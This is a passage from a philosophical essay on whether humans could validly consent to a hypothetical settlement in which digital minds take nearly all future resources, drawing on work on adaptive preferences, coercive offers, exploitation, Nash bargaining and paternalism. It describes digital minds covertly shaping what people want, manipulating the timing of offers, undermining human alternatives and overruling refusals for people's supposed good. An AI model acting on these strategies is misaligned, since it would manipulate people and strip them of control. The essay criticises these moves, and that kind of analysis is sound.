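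The same distinction could apply under the settlement. Suppose the digital minds had seized power unjustly and then built wonderful music schools. The pupils' love of music would be their own, as the pianist's is, but their indifference to governing would not be if they had lost interest because the digital minds had shut them out.

Enoch applies this to consent by imagining that his would-be composer, now converted to philosophy, tells a friend to take her instruments. If her preference changed because she lacked the talent to compose, her consent counts and the friend is not a thief. If it changed because someone had deprived her of musical opportunities or lied about her prospects, her consent may lack its full force, even if the friend had no part in the deprivation or the lie.

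### A shaper that does no other wrong

Enoch adds a rule to keep his criterion from being circular. The injustice that makes a preference nonautonomous cannot be the same violation of autonomy that the criterion is meant to explain. An earlier violation of the person's autonomy can count, because we can identify it independently.

The rule makes Ana's case difficult. Enoch can't cite a violation of her autonomy as the injustice, because whether secretly changing what she wanted violated her autonomy is the point in dispute. He would need an earlier wrong, or one that we can describe in other terms, such as the digital mind reading her private letters, breaking a promise to leave her alone or studying her after she had refused. If it did nothing of the kind, Ana has no deficit under the injustice criterion.

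Ben has none either, unless he had a right to hear the other side. Clara has one only if children have a right to learn what they might one day be asked to give up. A benevolent digital mind that respected every other right could therefore shape what people want as much as it liked without making their consent defective.

Besides injustice, Enoch mentions inner conflict, false beliefs, ignorance and lack of competence as sources of defects. A careless shaper would produce some of these, but a capable one could leave people competent, well informed and at peace with their wishes. Enoch thinks there may be no deficit at all in someone whom hardship has taught to want very little, if nobody wronged this person and they have no deeper desire for more. He leaves room for further conditions, and Colburn's requirement of freedom from covert influence would be an obvious one to add. It would cover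 Ana but probably not Ben.

The shaping might also be wrong for a reason unrelated to autonomy. A trustee who uses his position to win a place in an elderly client's will wrongs her by abusing her trust, even if she becomes truly fond of him. Similarly, digital minds arguably act unfairly whenever they shape a wish they stand to profit from. This account would satisfy Enoch's rule and apply to the settlement, from which they gain enormously. But it would not apply to a digital mind that shaped people's wishes purely for those people's good.

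### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, argues that people can form autonomous preferences under oppression. In one of his examples, a gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He cannot end the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. He comes to value the collective work and would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly caused this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

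The other counterexample is a society that believes men are naturally wise and so never criticizes or restrains boys. It treats girls as less capable, giving them freedom but correcting them when they are selfish or cruel. The men grow up with bad values and the women with good ones. The society is unjust to the women, but that does not seem to make their good values any less their own.

Enoch could reply that the activist may have made the preference his own, since he knows exactly how he came to value collective work and endorses it. He could also reply that the women resemble the kidnapped pianist, since sensible discipline gave them their values and would have done so in a just society too. But both replies depend heavily on what "in the appropriate way" means, which Enoch leaves largely to intuition.

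Pettigrew's other objection is that the criterion may be circular in a way that Enoch's rule does not prevent. Whether a society is oppressive depends partly on whether its members get what they want, not counting preferences produced by oppression. But on Enoch's account, whether oppression produced a preference depends on whether the society is oppressive. Other facts, such as hunger or violence, usually settle whether a society is oppressive, but Pettigrew imagines one where they don't. Women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward looking after oneself. Each sex grows up with moderate preferences that suit its roles, and everyone's preferences are satisfied. Either the preferences are sound and the society does not look oppressive, or the society is oppressive and the preferences are not sound. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact about which is true.

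A digital mind would create this situation on purpose if it instilled exactly the wishes that the settlement would satisfy. One response is to judge justice by something other than satisfied preferences. If justice concerned shares of resources, or what people had a right to, the settlement's split would be just or unjust whatever anyone had come to want. But then people's contentment would do nothing to justify the settlement, and its justice would depend entirely on what humans were entitled to before it.

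### Room to make up one's mind

In his 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew says he thinks some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support consent and others can't, depending on how they were formed. The host who gives away the ornament acquired self-denying preferences as protection from punishment, because someone who really has the preferences that others demand will never slip up. The patient who chooses the dangerous operation turned a belief learned from society into a preference.

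Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people with stigma and material penalties, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt gives in and has a child, still without wanting one. But raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Imaginative play that once seemed dull becomes a way to bond, and checking bad behaviour becomes a way to help the child discover who they are. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, although the preference behind it would not exist without the unjust pressure.

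In his view, Holt's preference differs because it came from attending to the thing itself. He compares this to Iris Murdoch's example of a woman, M, who finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified but, after long reflection, comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Attention like this leaves a person free to make up their own mind. Threats leave little room to do so. One-sided information leaves room but takes away the resources, such as access to other ways of thinking, and involuntary hypnosis leaves neither room nor resources.

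Ana's case is close to hypnosis. Ben has room, since he can think about the arguments for as long as he likes. Whether he has the resources depends on whether he can easily find people who will give him the arguments that the digital mind left out. If he can, he is like a juror who hears from both sides. If every teacher, newspaper and adviser relies on the same digital minds, he is closer to the patient, even though everything he has heard is true.

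Clara's schools gave her years of close attention to music, mathematics and sport, and her love of them is as much her own as Holt's love of the child. But the preference that matters for the settlement is between that life and one that includes a say over the future, and she has attended only to the first. Holt, by contrast, had lived without a child before living with one. On Pettigrew's account, then, Clara could consent to more music, but her consent to giving up a say has little to support it.

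If Holt's consent to a second child is effective, that does not show that the pressure to have the first was acceptable. Similarly, people who came to love life under the settlement might validly agree to renew it, but their agreement would not justify an earlier decision to impose it on them.

A harder question is whether people have the room that Pettigrew requires when a digital mind directs their attention. Holt's partner forced Holt to spend time with a child but did not decide what Holt would notice, and could not know that Holt would come to love it. Holt might have found the play as dull as ever. A digital mind could pick the child, the hour and the moments worth noticing, and know in advance what Holt would feel. This need not be deceptive, because Holt would still be attending to a real child and drawing conclusions from it. But once someone else selects which aspects of a thing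 a person sees, attending to it starts to resemble hearing the arguments that Ben heard.

Perhaps foresight is harmless as long as the person controls what to look at next. Holt could watch the child on bad days as well as good ones, and M could have gone back to the memories that counted against her daughter-in-law. Clara would need to spend long enough in a working government to form her own view of it, and to choose which parts to examine. The digital minds would have to let her see its attractions as well as its paperwork. They could still predict her decision, but they would no longer choose what she based it on.

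## Can an offer be too good to accept freely?

Digital minds might win people's consent through generous terms alone. A woman who cares about having a say over the future could, with regret, sign away that say because the settlement promises her family excellent health, long lives and more wealth than they could use. Nobody has lied to her, threatened her or tried to change what she wants, but she may still feel that she had no real choice or that the digital minds took advantage of her.

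### Threats, offers and baselines

Much of the modern debate starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, roughly, that one person coerces another by credibly announcing that he will make an action worse for her than not doing it. He must intend the announcement to stop her, and she must refrain partly because of it.

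Offers can have the same form as threats. "Your money or your life" is robbery when a man says it in an alley, but a company selling a life-saving drug makes much the same proposal. A threat, unlike an offer, leaves people who refuse it worse off than they would normally be, a point of comparison philosophers call the baseline. Someone who refuses the robber falls below the baseline, while someone who refuses to buy a holiday just goes without one, as he would have anyway.

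Nozick saw that "normal" can mean either what a person can expect or what they are morally entitled to. He imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer by the first baseline, since refusing would only bring the usual beating, but a threat by the second. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave surely prefers the moral one.

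Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a leading book on coercion, consistently uses the moral baseline. He counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave people worse off than they ought to be, and as coercive if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Two cases from Enoch support this view. A drug company that supplies a medicine only to people who pay does not necessarily coerce them, but a thief who steals a patient's medicine and sells it back to her does coerce her, because she was already entitled to it.

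The choice of baseline determines whether the settlement is an offer at all.

| What happens to people who refuse the settlement | Compared with what they expected | Compared with what they are entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| They keep what they have, including their say | Offer | Offer |
| The digital minds take control anyway, as everyone expected, and those who refuse get nothing | Offer | Threat, if humans are entitled to a say |
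| The digital minds suddenly stop providing free medical care | Threat | Threat only if people had a right to that care |

A powerful enough party can choose what other people expect. If digital minds spent thirty years taking over farms, power stations and parliaments, people would come to expect to lose everything, and the digital minds could then present a settlement as a gift. Nozick's solution, which is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, protects people who still want a say, because they would prefer the moral baseline. It does little for their contented great-grandchildren, who might have no preference between the baselines. Always using the moral baseline avoids this problem, but it requires a view of what humans are entitled to.

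### Can an offer coerce?

Nozick argued that a low wage offer isn't coercive merely because the worker would otherwise starve, since the employer is within his rights to make it. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, pointed out that this answer treats coercion as an essentially moral concept. He proposed comparing the worker's position with the one she would be in if the employer had not interfered. Suppose a destitute woman on an island can either work for a pittance or starve. An employer who simply arrives with a job is not coercing her, but one who has also been stopping people from building boats is, because without him she could have left for something better.

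The encyclopedia suggests that the coercion in this case lies in stopping the boats, not in the job offer. Either way, the result of the test depends on what the digital minds did before they proposed the settlement. If they had sabotaged human attempts to settle other planets or to build AI systems loyal to humans, the 0.01% would resemble the island wage. If they had only worked faster and invented more, the offer would not be coercive under Zimmerman's test, even if humans were just as dependent on them. Joan McGregor would be less lenient. She thinks an offer can coerce if the weaker party has nowhere else to turn, the stronger party can influence whether something terrible happens to the weaker one, and the stronger party takes advantage of this.

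Joel Feinberg discards baselines and asks how much pressure a proposal puts on someone's will. On his account, a tempting enough offer could coerce a person just as a threat does. A trivial threat could too, if it frightens the person enough, such as a threat to pat someone on the back who is terrified of it. Harry Frankfurt also allows for coercive offers, because his test is whether a desire is so powerful that it would move the person even if she thought it unreasonable to act on it.

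Frankfurt's condition distinguishes two kinds of irresistible offer. A patient offered a free and safe cure for cancer may find it impossible to refuse because she has overwhelming reason to accept, and nobody thinks she accepts unfreely. A gambling addict offered unlimited credit may also find it impossible to refuse, although he knows he should. If the settlement is irresistible in the way the cure is, its attractiveness does not undermine consent. It would be a problem if the digital minds had designed the offer to work on people as the credit works on the addict, perhaps by letting them sample its pleasures for a week and asking them to sign on the last evening.

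### Paying people to take risks

Research ethicists have studied this worry, which they call undue inducement, in clinical trials that pay volunteers to take part. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, separate several problems that go by this name. A large payment might make people misjudge the risks, tempt ineligible people to hide their medical history, or be irresistible to people who would rather not take part.

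The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has long dismissed the worry about risk. In the subtitle of *Undue inducement* (2005), he asked whether the idea was "nonsense on stilts". According to Al and colleagues, he reasons that an ethics committee approves a trial only if its risks are reasonable, so a volunteer who joins for the money has not agreed to anything unreasonable. If the trial is too dangerous, the committee has failed, and lowering the payment would not make the trial acceptable.

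Scott Halpern and colleagues tested whether payment makes people careless about risk. They added experiments to two real clinical trials, one on ways to quit smoking and the other on encouraging hospital patients to walk. They randomly assigned each patient one of three offers.

| Trial | People | Agreed with no payment | Agreed with the smaller payment | Agreed with the larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
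| Stopping smoking | 654 | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 642 | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

If money made people pay less attention to risk, it should have had a stronger effect on those who thought the trial was risky. The researchers measured this with a ratio in which 1 means that perceived risk made no difference to the effect of money. Physician's Weekly reports that they decided beforehand to rule out undue inducement if the upper confidence limit for this ratio was below 2. The limits were 1.15 for the smoking trial and 0.99 for the walking trial. Larger offers also did not significantly reduce the time patients spent reading about the risks or how well they understood the trial.

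The smoking trial provides the better evidence, because payment did not increase enrolment in the walking trial and so can hardly have persuaded anyone unduly there. But both trials tested only one meaning of undue inducement. According to MDedge's *Study finds paying people to participate in clinical trials is not unethical*, an invited commentary objected that bioethicists do not agree on what the term means. Halpern conceded that the study had not answered every question about incentives.

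Researchers in the trials also tested whether payment mostly drew in people with low incomes, and found no sign that it did. But Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that incentives were associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. They welcome this because trials should include the kinds of people who will use the treatments. Someone who sees taking part as a burden could view the same result less favourably.

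Al and colleagues accept that payment does not seem to distort how people see risks, but they think large incentives can still make participation less voluntary. They worry about someone who does not want to join but enrols because she needs the money. They suggest a provisional limit of 100 euros on incentives, not counting compensation for time and expenses. But if needing the money is enough to make a choice involuntary, many ordinary jobs are involuntary too. Many people would rather not work night shifts but do so for the pay, and capping their wages would leave them with the same unpleasant options and less money. A better objection would show that the payment stopped people from acting on their own judgment, as the credit does with the gambler.

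Emanuel's argument is reassuring only if someone independent has judged the risks. No committee of humans could judge the settlement as well as the digital minds that wrote it, and a committee of digital minds might share the interests of those that did. People who signed would also be certain to lose their say over the future, whereas a trial volunteer accepts only a small chance of harm. They could fully understand this and sign anyway, so the deal could be a bad one even if payment never distorts how people see risk.

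### Deals that help the people they wrong

Payments can also be too small. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* explains that in poor communities, a generous payment may be hard to refuse, while a low one may exploit people with few other sources of cash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. Wertheimer drew attention to cases in which both sides agree and both gain. A trader who demands $1,000 for water from a hiker lost in the desert exploits her, even though she is far better off with the water than with the money.

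Comparing shares of the benefit doesn't show that the trader exploits the hiker. If she values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the total gain, so by that measure she exploits him. Digital minds could use the same arithmetic to defend the settlement by arguing that a very good life is worth a great deal to each person who signs.

Wertheimer instead asks what price people would pay in a competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. By that standard, the hiker would pay a dollar or two. For the settlement, we could imagine several rival groups of digital minds that all wanted humanity's agreement. If that agreement were worth a great deal to them, they would bid against one another, and 0.01% might look like a very low price. If it were worth nothing to them, they wouldn't bid, but then it would be odd to ask for signatures at all.

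Other theorists disagree about whether it matters how the weaker party became weak. Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation requires an earlier injustice that lets one side gain more and leaves the other with less. Matt Zwolinski disagrees, because he thinks a rescuer who demands a stranded man's entire fortune exploits him even if the man was stranded through his own poor planning. Benjamin Ferguson argues that people who gain from unfair deals are exploiters only if they believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other side. Unfair deals are so common, he says, that most people make them without knowing who got too much. Digital minds that could work out the fair terms better than anyone would have little excuse for not knowing.

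### How can a deal be worse than no deal?

Suppose a man drives to a disaster area and sells generators at four times the usual price. His customers buy willingly and are glad to have the generators. His neighbour, who also owns generators, stays at home. If the neighbour has done nothing wrong, it is hard to see how the seller could have acted worse than him, since the seller helped people and the neighbour did not.

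Philosophers call the principle behind this puzzle the nonworseness claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if one has a right not to deal, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else is harmed. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. Someone who accepts it can conclude that the seller is less blameworthy than he seems, or that the neighbour is more blameworthy.

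One could resist the claim by pointing out that the seller had a third option, charging a fair price. The philosopher Joe Horton describes a similar case in which a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can rescue them, but will lose both arms whether they save one child or both. Given the sacrifice, it would be permissible to save neither, but it would be wrong to save only one when saving both requires no further sacrifice. Likewise, the digital minds might have no duty to offer humans anything and still do wrong by offering 0.01%, if they could make a better offer while giving up almost nothing. Raising the human share tenfold would reduce theirs from 99.99% to 99.9%.

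The settlement may not meet the conditions of the nonworseness claim. Digital minds that already controlled what rightfully belonged to humans would not be free to walk away. The deal would also affect people who never signed it, including the great-grandchildren. And the humans' consent may be defective because digital minds shaped the preferences behind it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people give valid consent in many standard cases of exploitation, so many of these cases are not wrong. That argument offers less support to a party that can produce the consent it needs by shaping preferences.

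Stopping an unfair deal may be a mistake. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, which concerns sweatshops, argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. For example, a ban on overpriced generators could leave people without power. Wertheimer replies that a ban can help if the seller has no competitors, because he may then sell at a reasonable price rather than not sell at all. If human consent were valuable to the digital minds, people could likewise agree to reject any offer below some minimum. But this would fail if the digital minds could do nearly as well without a deal.

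### What the alternative does to the price

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems in 1950. It selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from what that side would have without a deal. Suppose a seller will accept at least $100 for her phone and a buyer will pay at most $200. If money is equally valuable to both, a price of $150 gives each a gain of 50, for a product of 2,500. A price of $160 would give gains of 60 and 40, for a product of 2,400.

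The following figures are invented to illustrate how the same method would apply to humans and digital minds. Total resources are 1, and humans would hold one millionth without a deal. Human well-being is logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount. The digital minds' well-being is linear, so each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. If x is the human share and d is what the digital minds would hold without a deal, the Nash solution maximizes

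[ln x − ln 0.000001] × [(1 − x) − d].

Setting the derivative to zero gives x × (1 + ln(1,000,000x)) = 1 − d. There is no simple formula for x, but trial and error finds it quickly. The last column shows what humans would get if their well-being were linear too.

| What the digital minds would hold without a deal | Human share | Increase over one millionth | Human share if human well-being were linear |
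|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 8% | About 81,000 times | About 50% |
| 99.9% | About 0.016% | About 160 times | About 0.05% |

Both deals leave humans far richer, yet one gives them about 500 times as much as the other. The difference comes entirely from what the digital minds could do without an agreement. If they would hold 99.9% anyway, the two sides are bargaining only over the remaining 0.1%, which they might otherwise waste in conflict. By the same formula, the settlement's 0.01% is the Nash solution if the digital minds would hold about 99.94% without a deal.

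The size of the gain to humans does not show that a deal is fair. Nor does the Nash solution, because it takes the position before the bargain as given. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled must sell her phone quickly for whatever she can get. The burglary lowers the Nash price. If digital minds had acquired their 99.9% by taking it from humans, a share of 0.016% would likewise reward them for taking it.

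In the last column, humans with logarithmic well-being receive 8% instead of 50% because their early gains matter so much to them and later gains so little. Moving from one millionth to 1% gives them twice as much extra well-being as moving from 1% to everything. People who are easily satisfied therefore get less from the bargain. This is more troubling when one party can shape the other's preferences. If digital minds could teach humans to be content with little before negotiations began, the digital minds would get a larger share, and each side's share would still be correct under the Nash formula.

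### Offers that people accept and regret

An offer can also harm people by being available at the wrong moment. AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Devil's Offers* discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which powerful machine minds give adults almost anything they ask for, including the means to alter their own brains. The law allows any peaceful activity. A man who destroys his own judgment in a moment of anger stays that way, because nobody may cure him against his will.

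Yudkowsky objects to living in a world where one lapse in a lifetime can be fatal. As a rough illustration, suppose someone has a one in 10,000 chance each day of accepting a permanent offer that she would normally reject. If the offer stays open for fifty years, she has about an 84% chance of accepting it at some point. A stronger will would lower the daily chance, but a party that could predict her worst days could time its offer to them.

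An extra option can hurt people who misjudge their options or give in to temptation. Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Harmful Options*, explains that someone who knows a new option is worse than her present choice can keep choosing as before. But even a perfectly rational person might be worse off if the offer changed how others treated her. Once the settlement was available, a mother who declined it would have to explain to her children why they were poorer than their friends.

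Yudkowsky thinks that a benevolent superintelligence might decline to offer some choices. He distinguishes this from taking away abilities people have gained by their own efforts. Someone who wanted to rewire her brain could study neuroscience until she could do it, and he hopes that by then she would know better. He places the sale of dangerous powers in a market somewhere between these cases. Requiring people to gain the ability themselves is a weak safeguard, since a brilliant neuroscientist can be as reckless or unhappy as anyone else. It would also do nothing for people who need expert help to make a change that would benefit them.

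Withholding an offer is usually a smaller intrusion than blocking a choice that people can already make. Blocking a choice raises the harder question of when anyone may overrule them. But if only one party can provide something, the difference almost disappears. Digital minds that never offered humans a cure for ageing would decide the matter as surely as if they had banned it. For the settlement, they could reduce the danger without withholding anything, by offering it rarely or letting people withdraw for some years after signing.

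### Contracts between humans and AIs

Courts can already refuse to enforce some bargains between unequal parties, such as a contract that someone signed under duress or one that a trusted adviser obtained by abusing their position. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking first although both would do better at peace. If AIs could rely on their agreements, many small trades over time would give both sides something to lose by attacking.

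At the start, AIs would be the weaker party. They could not own anything without human permission, and their developers could switch them off or change what they wanted. The bargaining example in which digital minds hold nothing without a deal, and humans get 8%, describes this stage. But if the digital minds had nothing only because humans forbade them to own anything, then humans would be like the employer who stops people from building boats, and the 8% would not be fairer just because it favoured humans.

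The positions could later reverse, in which case humans would do much better by bargaining early than by waiting. But an early agreement would help them only if it held after the digital minds became stronger. Contract law normally relies on courts that can force either party to comply, but a human court might be unable to force a digital mind to do anything.

Salib and Goldstein's reasoning also supports a different kind of bargain from the settlement, a long series of small trades. Each side can stop dealing if the other cheats, so neither has to trust the other very far. Under the settlement, humans would give up their say over nearly everything in a single trade. If the very good life turned out to be less good than promised, they would have little left to withhold.

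## May a more capable mind overrule people because their preferences have adapted?

Suppose that digital minds offer the settlement on fair terms, explain it fully and leave people's wants alone, and most people still refuse. The digital minds believe that everyone would be better off under it. Having studied adaptive preferences, they reason as follows:

1. People refuse the settlement because their preferences have adapted to living under human control.
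2. Adapted preferences have less authority than other preferences.
3. The digital minds know better than people do what is good for people.
4. So the digital minds may impose the settlement on people for their own good.

The conclusion is an extreme form of paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe this will be good for them. Digital minds that also wanted the 99.99% for themselves would not be acting paternalistically under this definition, so the argument is strongest if they care only about human welfare.

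In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never enough to justify compelling him. Others may reason with him, persuade him or plead with him, but they may use force only to prevent harm to someone else.

### Whose preferences have adapted?

The first step is somewhat plausible. Until digital minds existed, people could live only under human control, and people often come to value what they cannot escape. But their refusal does well on Elster's test, which is whether a preference survives once the missing option appears. The alternative to human control is now available, and people still don't want it. Adaptation may still play a part in their refusal because, as Mongin pointed out, habits can outlast the conditions that formed them.

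Some refusals would have nothing to do with adaptation. A woman might refuse the settlement because nobody could make the digital minds keep their promises once humans had given up their say. Observers convinced that the settlement was good for her could easily mistake this reasonable distrust for attachment to the familiar.

Outsiders have made similar mistakes about poor women. Khader, who defines adaptive preferences by their conflict with flourishing, warns development workers against blaming a woman's psychology for what her circumstances impose on her. She also warns that they may overlook the trade-offs a woman is making, or mistake a different way of life for a deprived one. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to picturing women in other cultures as either prisoners or dupes of patriarchy, because many of them knowingly bargain with it.

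Enoch thinks that calling a preference adaptive need not insult the person who holds it. If injustice has shaped a woman's preference, the fault lies in her situation, and saying so does not question her agency. But he accepts that outsiders will often find it hard to tell an adapted preference from a sensible choice among bad options, and he treats this as a reason for caution.

If the digital minds imposed the settlement and people became content with it, that contentment would also have less authority by the second step, because people would have become content after losing the alternative. This would weaken any defense that pointed to how content people were. A human government could even use the same four steps to stop its citizens from signing, on the ground that hardship had taught them to want nothing more than comfort.

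Rulers have defended their power by pointing to their subjects' contentment. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) recalls that defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh described enslaved people as the happiest in the world. Northern visitors who heard them singing in the fields thought they looked happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. The example doesn't support a claim that strong, but it does show how badly observers can misread signs of contentment, and slave owners had a strong motive to misread them.

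### What a weaker preference permits

Even if some refusals rest on adapted preferences, the second step does not hold for all of them. On Enoch's criterion, a preference loses authority when injustice towards the person shaped it, and many people who value human self-government did not come to value it because they were wronged. Where injustice did shape the preference, Enoch accepts what he calls a dangerous conclusion, that the usual reason for leaving the person's choice alone becomes weaker and may disappear.

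Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed stopping it by force, because the women had entered it voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill should have asked how they came to be willing.

But losing a reason against interfering does not give a reason to interfere. Enoch adds that other reasons against it remain, since interventions have downsides and often fail, and outsiders can seldom be sure what shaped a preference. The person may also still have the right to decide, because this kind of autonomy deficit weakens non-alienation but not sovereignty. The patient who refuses a transfusion because he is terrified of needles would gladly lose his fear, but the decision is still his. Enoch leaves open how strong the reasons for interfering must be to outweigh sovereignty when non-alienation no longer supports it.

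He also suggests a remedy that overrules nobody. If a state finds that injustice has narrowed what people want, it can change the conditions and make better options available. Digital minds could likewise offer several versions of the settlement, including some that give humans a larger say.

Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how far it may go. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage and is acting voluntarily. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. Separately, paternalists disagree about whether they may override people's goals. A weak paternalist corrects only the means people choose, for instance by making drivers who value safety wear seat belts. A strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he cares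 more about the wind in his hair than about safety.

| View | What digital minds could do when people refuse the settlement |
|---|---|
| Soft paternalism | Check that people understand the offer and are choosing voluntarily, then accept their answer |
| Hard paternalism | Sometimes impose the settlement even on people who refuse it knowingly and voluntarily |
| Weak paternalism | Impose it only on people who want a say merely as a means to a good life, if they are wrong about the means |
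| Strong paternalism | Impose it also on people who want a say for its own sake |

The digital minds might present their argument as soft paternalism by claiming that an adapted refusal is not really voluntary. According to Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. The man at the bridge can end the intervention by showing that he knows about the damage. People who refused the settlement could end it only by agreeing, because the digital minds would attribute every further refusal to the same adaptation. The intervention would therefore be hard paternalism.

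### Who is the better judge?

Mill distrusted people who claim to know what is good for others, partly because even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider. This reason would be much weaker against a digital mind that had studied her for decades and could predict her moods better than she could. But such a mind could still miss harms with no outward sign, as healthy people do when they underestimate other people's pain. It also could not learn from predicting her moods whether having a say over the future is valuable in itself.

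Mill also argues that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it usually does so wrongly, because it consults its own preferences instead of that person's. This argument would apply strongly to digital minds that stood to gain from the settlement, and less to disinterested ones. Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that utilitarian arguments like these can establish only a presumption against interfering. A sufficiently good and impartial judge could rebut that presumption.

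Mill's other argument would apply even to a perfect judge. He thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use, and that people who let others choose their plan of life need no ability except imitation. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing human beings with them would be a considerable loss. He also thought that if a person has a reasonable amount of sense and experience, her own way of arranging her life is best because it is hers.

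The argument against the settlement is less decisive than it may appear. People would still choose their work, friends and beliefs, and few individuals today have any real influence over the distant future. But a society that never makes large decisions may lose the ability to make them. Krook describes a future in which a benevolent AI puts the whole human race under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot. As people handed over more decisions, they would lose the skills to make them. The third step would then become truer because the digital minds had acted on it, so people's later incompetence would not be evidence that the takeover had been justified.

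Mill made an exception to his own harm principle that resembles the digital minds' argument. He excluded children and what he called backward societies from its protection, and he thought despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill worked for the East India Company, which then governed much of India. In both his exception and the digital minds' argument, the party in power also decides whether the others are ready to choose and whether its rule has improved them.

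Mill's principle has another gap. He allowed the strong man of genius only "freedom to point out the way", because compelling others would stunt them and corrupt him. For a human genius, pointing out the way is very different from compelling. A digital mind whose persuasion almost never failed could follow this rule and still get the same result as force.

### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

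Suppose the digital minds do know best. The political philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and objects to it by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them, but he does not think this gives them authority over anyone.

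He explained one reason in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. Even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and it is wrong to expect them to accept expertise as grounds for enforcing a decision. If digital minds were right about everything else for a century, doubting their competence might become unreasonable, but people could still reasonably doubt their impartiality about a deal that gave the digital minds nearly everything.

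The economist's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* introduces a reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who thinks that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others even if expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. This is a serious challenge, because a say over the rest of the universe's resources is partly power over digital minds and future people, and Mill's argument protects only people's control over their own lives. Brennan's reply might justify ending human control over the affairs of digital minds, but it would not entitle digital minds to govern humans. It also rests on what humans owe to others, so it would apply whether or not humans' preferences had adapted.

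In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says that his question may sometimes have a satisfactory answer. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had already proposed one. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a patient does better by taking the dose her pharmacist tells her to than by working it out herself. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

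This would give digital minds a good claim to authority over drug doses and bridge safety. The settlement is different, because people should plausibly decide for themselves whether to permanently give up their say over the future. Daniel Viehoff raises another difficulty in *Authority and Expertise*. An expert's instructions justify her authority only if they make up for a weakness in people's own judgment. If people find it as hard to identify a trustworthy expert as to find the right answer, following her does not help them. Citizens of a diverse society may also have reason to trust different experts, in which case no expert has authority over all of them. A long record of good medical advice would be little evidence that digital minds were honest about what they stood to gain from the settlement.

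On Raz's view, whether people's preferences have adapted also does not affect whether digital minds have authority over them. Digital minds that met his standard would have authority even over people whose refusal was fully autonomous, and those that did not meet it would not gain authority by showing that people's preferences had adapted.

### The appeal to a "real" self

Digital minds could deny that they were overruling anyone by claiming that people already agreed deep down. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, warned against this move in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. Positive freedom makes it easy to divide a person into a higher, "real" self and a lower self that gets in its way. Political movements then identified the real self with reason, the nation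 or a class, and claimed that forcing people to obey set them free.

Berlin did not rule out all coercion for people's own good, and thought it could sometimes benefit them. He objected to the claim that their real selves have willed it, so it is not coercion. Someone who calls force freedom can avoid having to justify it. Digital minds face the same temptation whenever they appeal to what people would want if they were wiser.

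But Berlin also rejected the idea that freedom is only being able to do what one wants, because a tyrant could then free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed. A person can therefore criticize how a preference arose and still deny that its origin entitles others to override it.

### Respecting the wishes of someone you can steer

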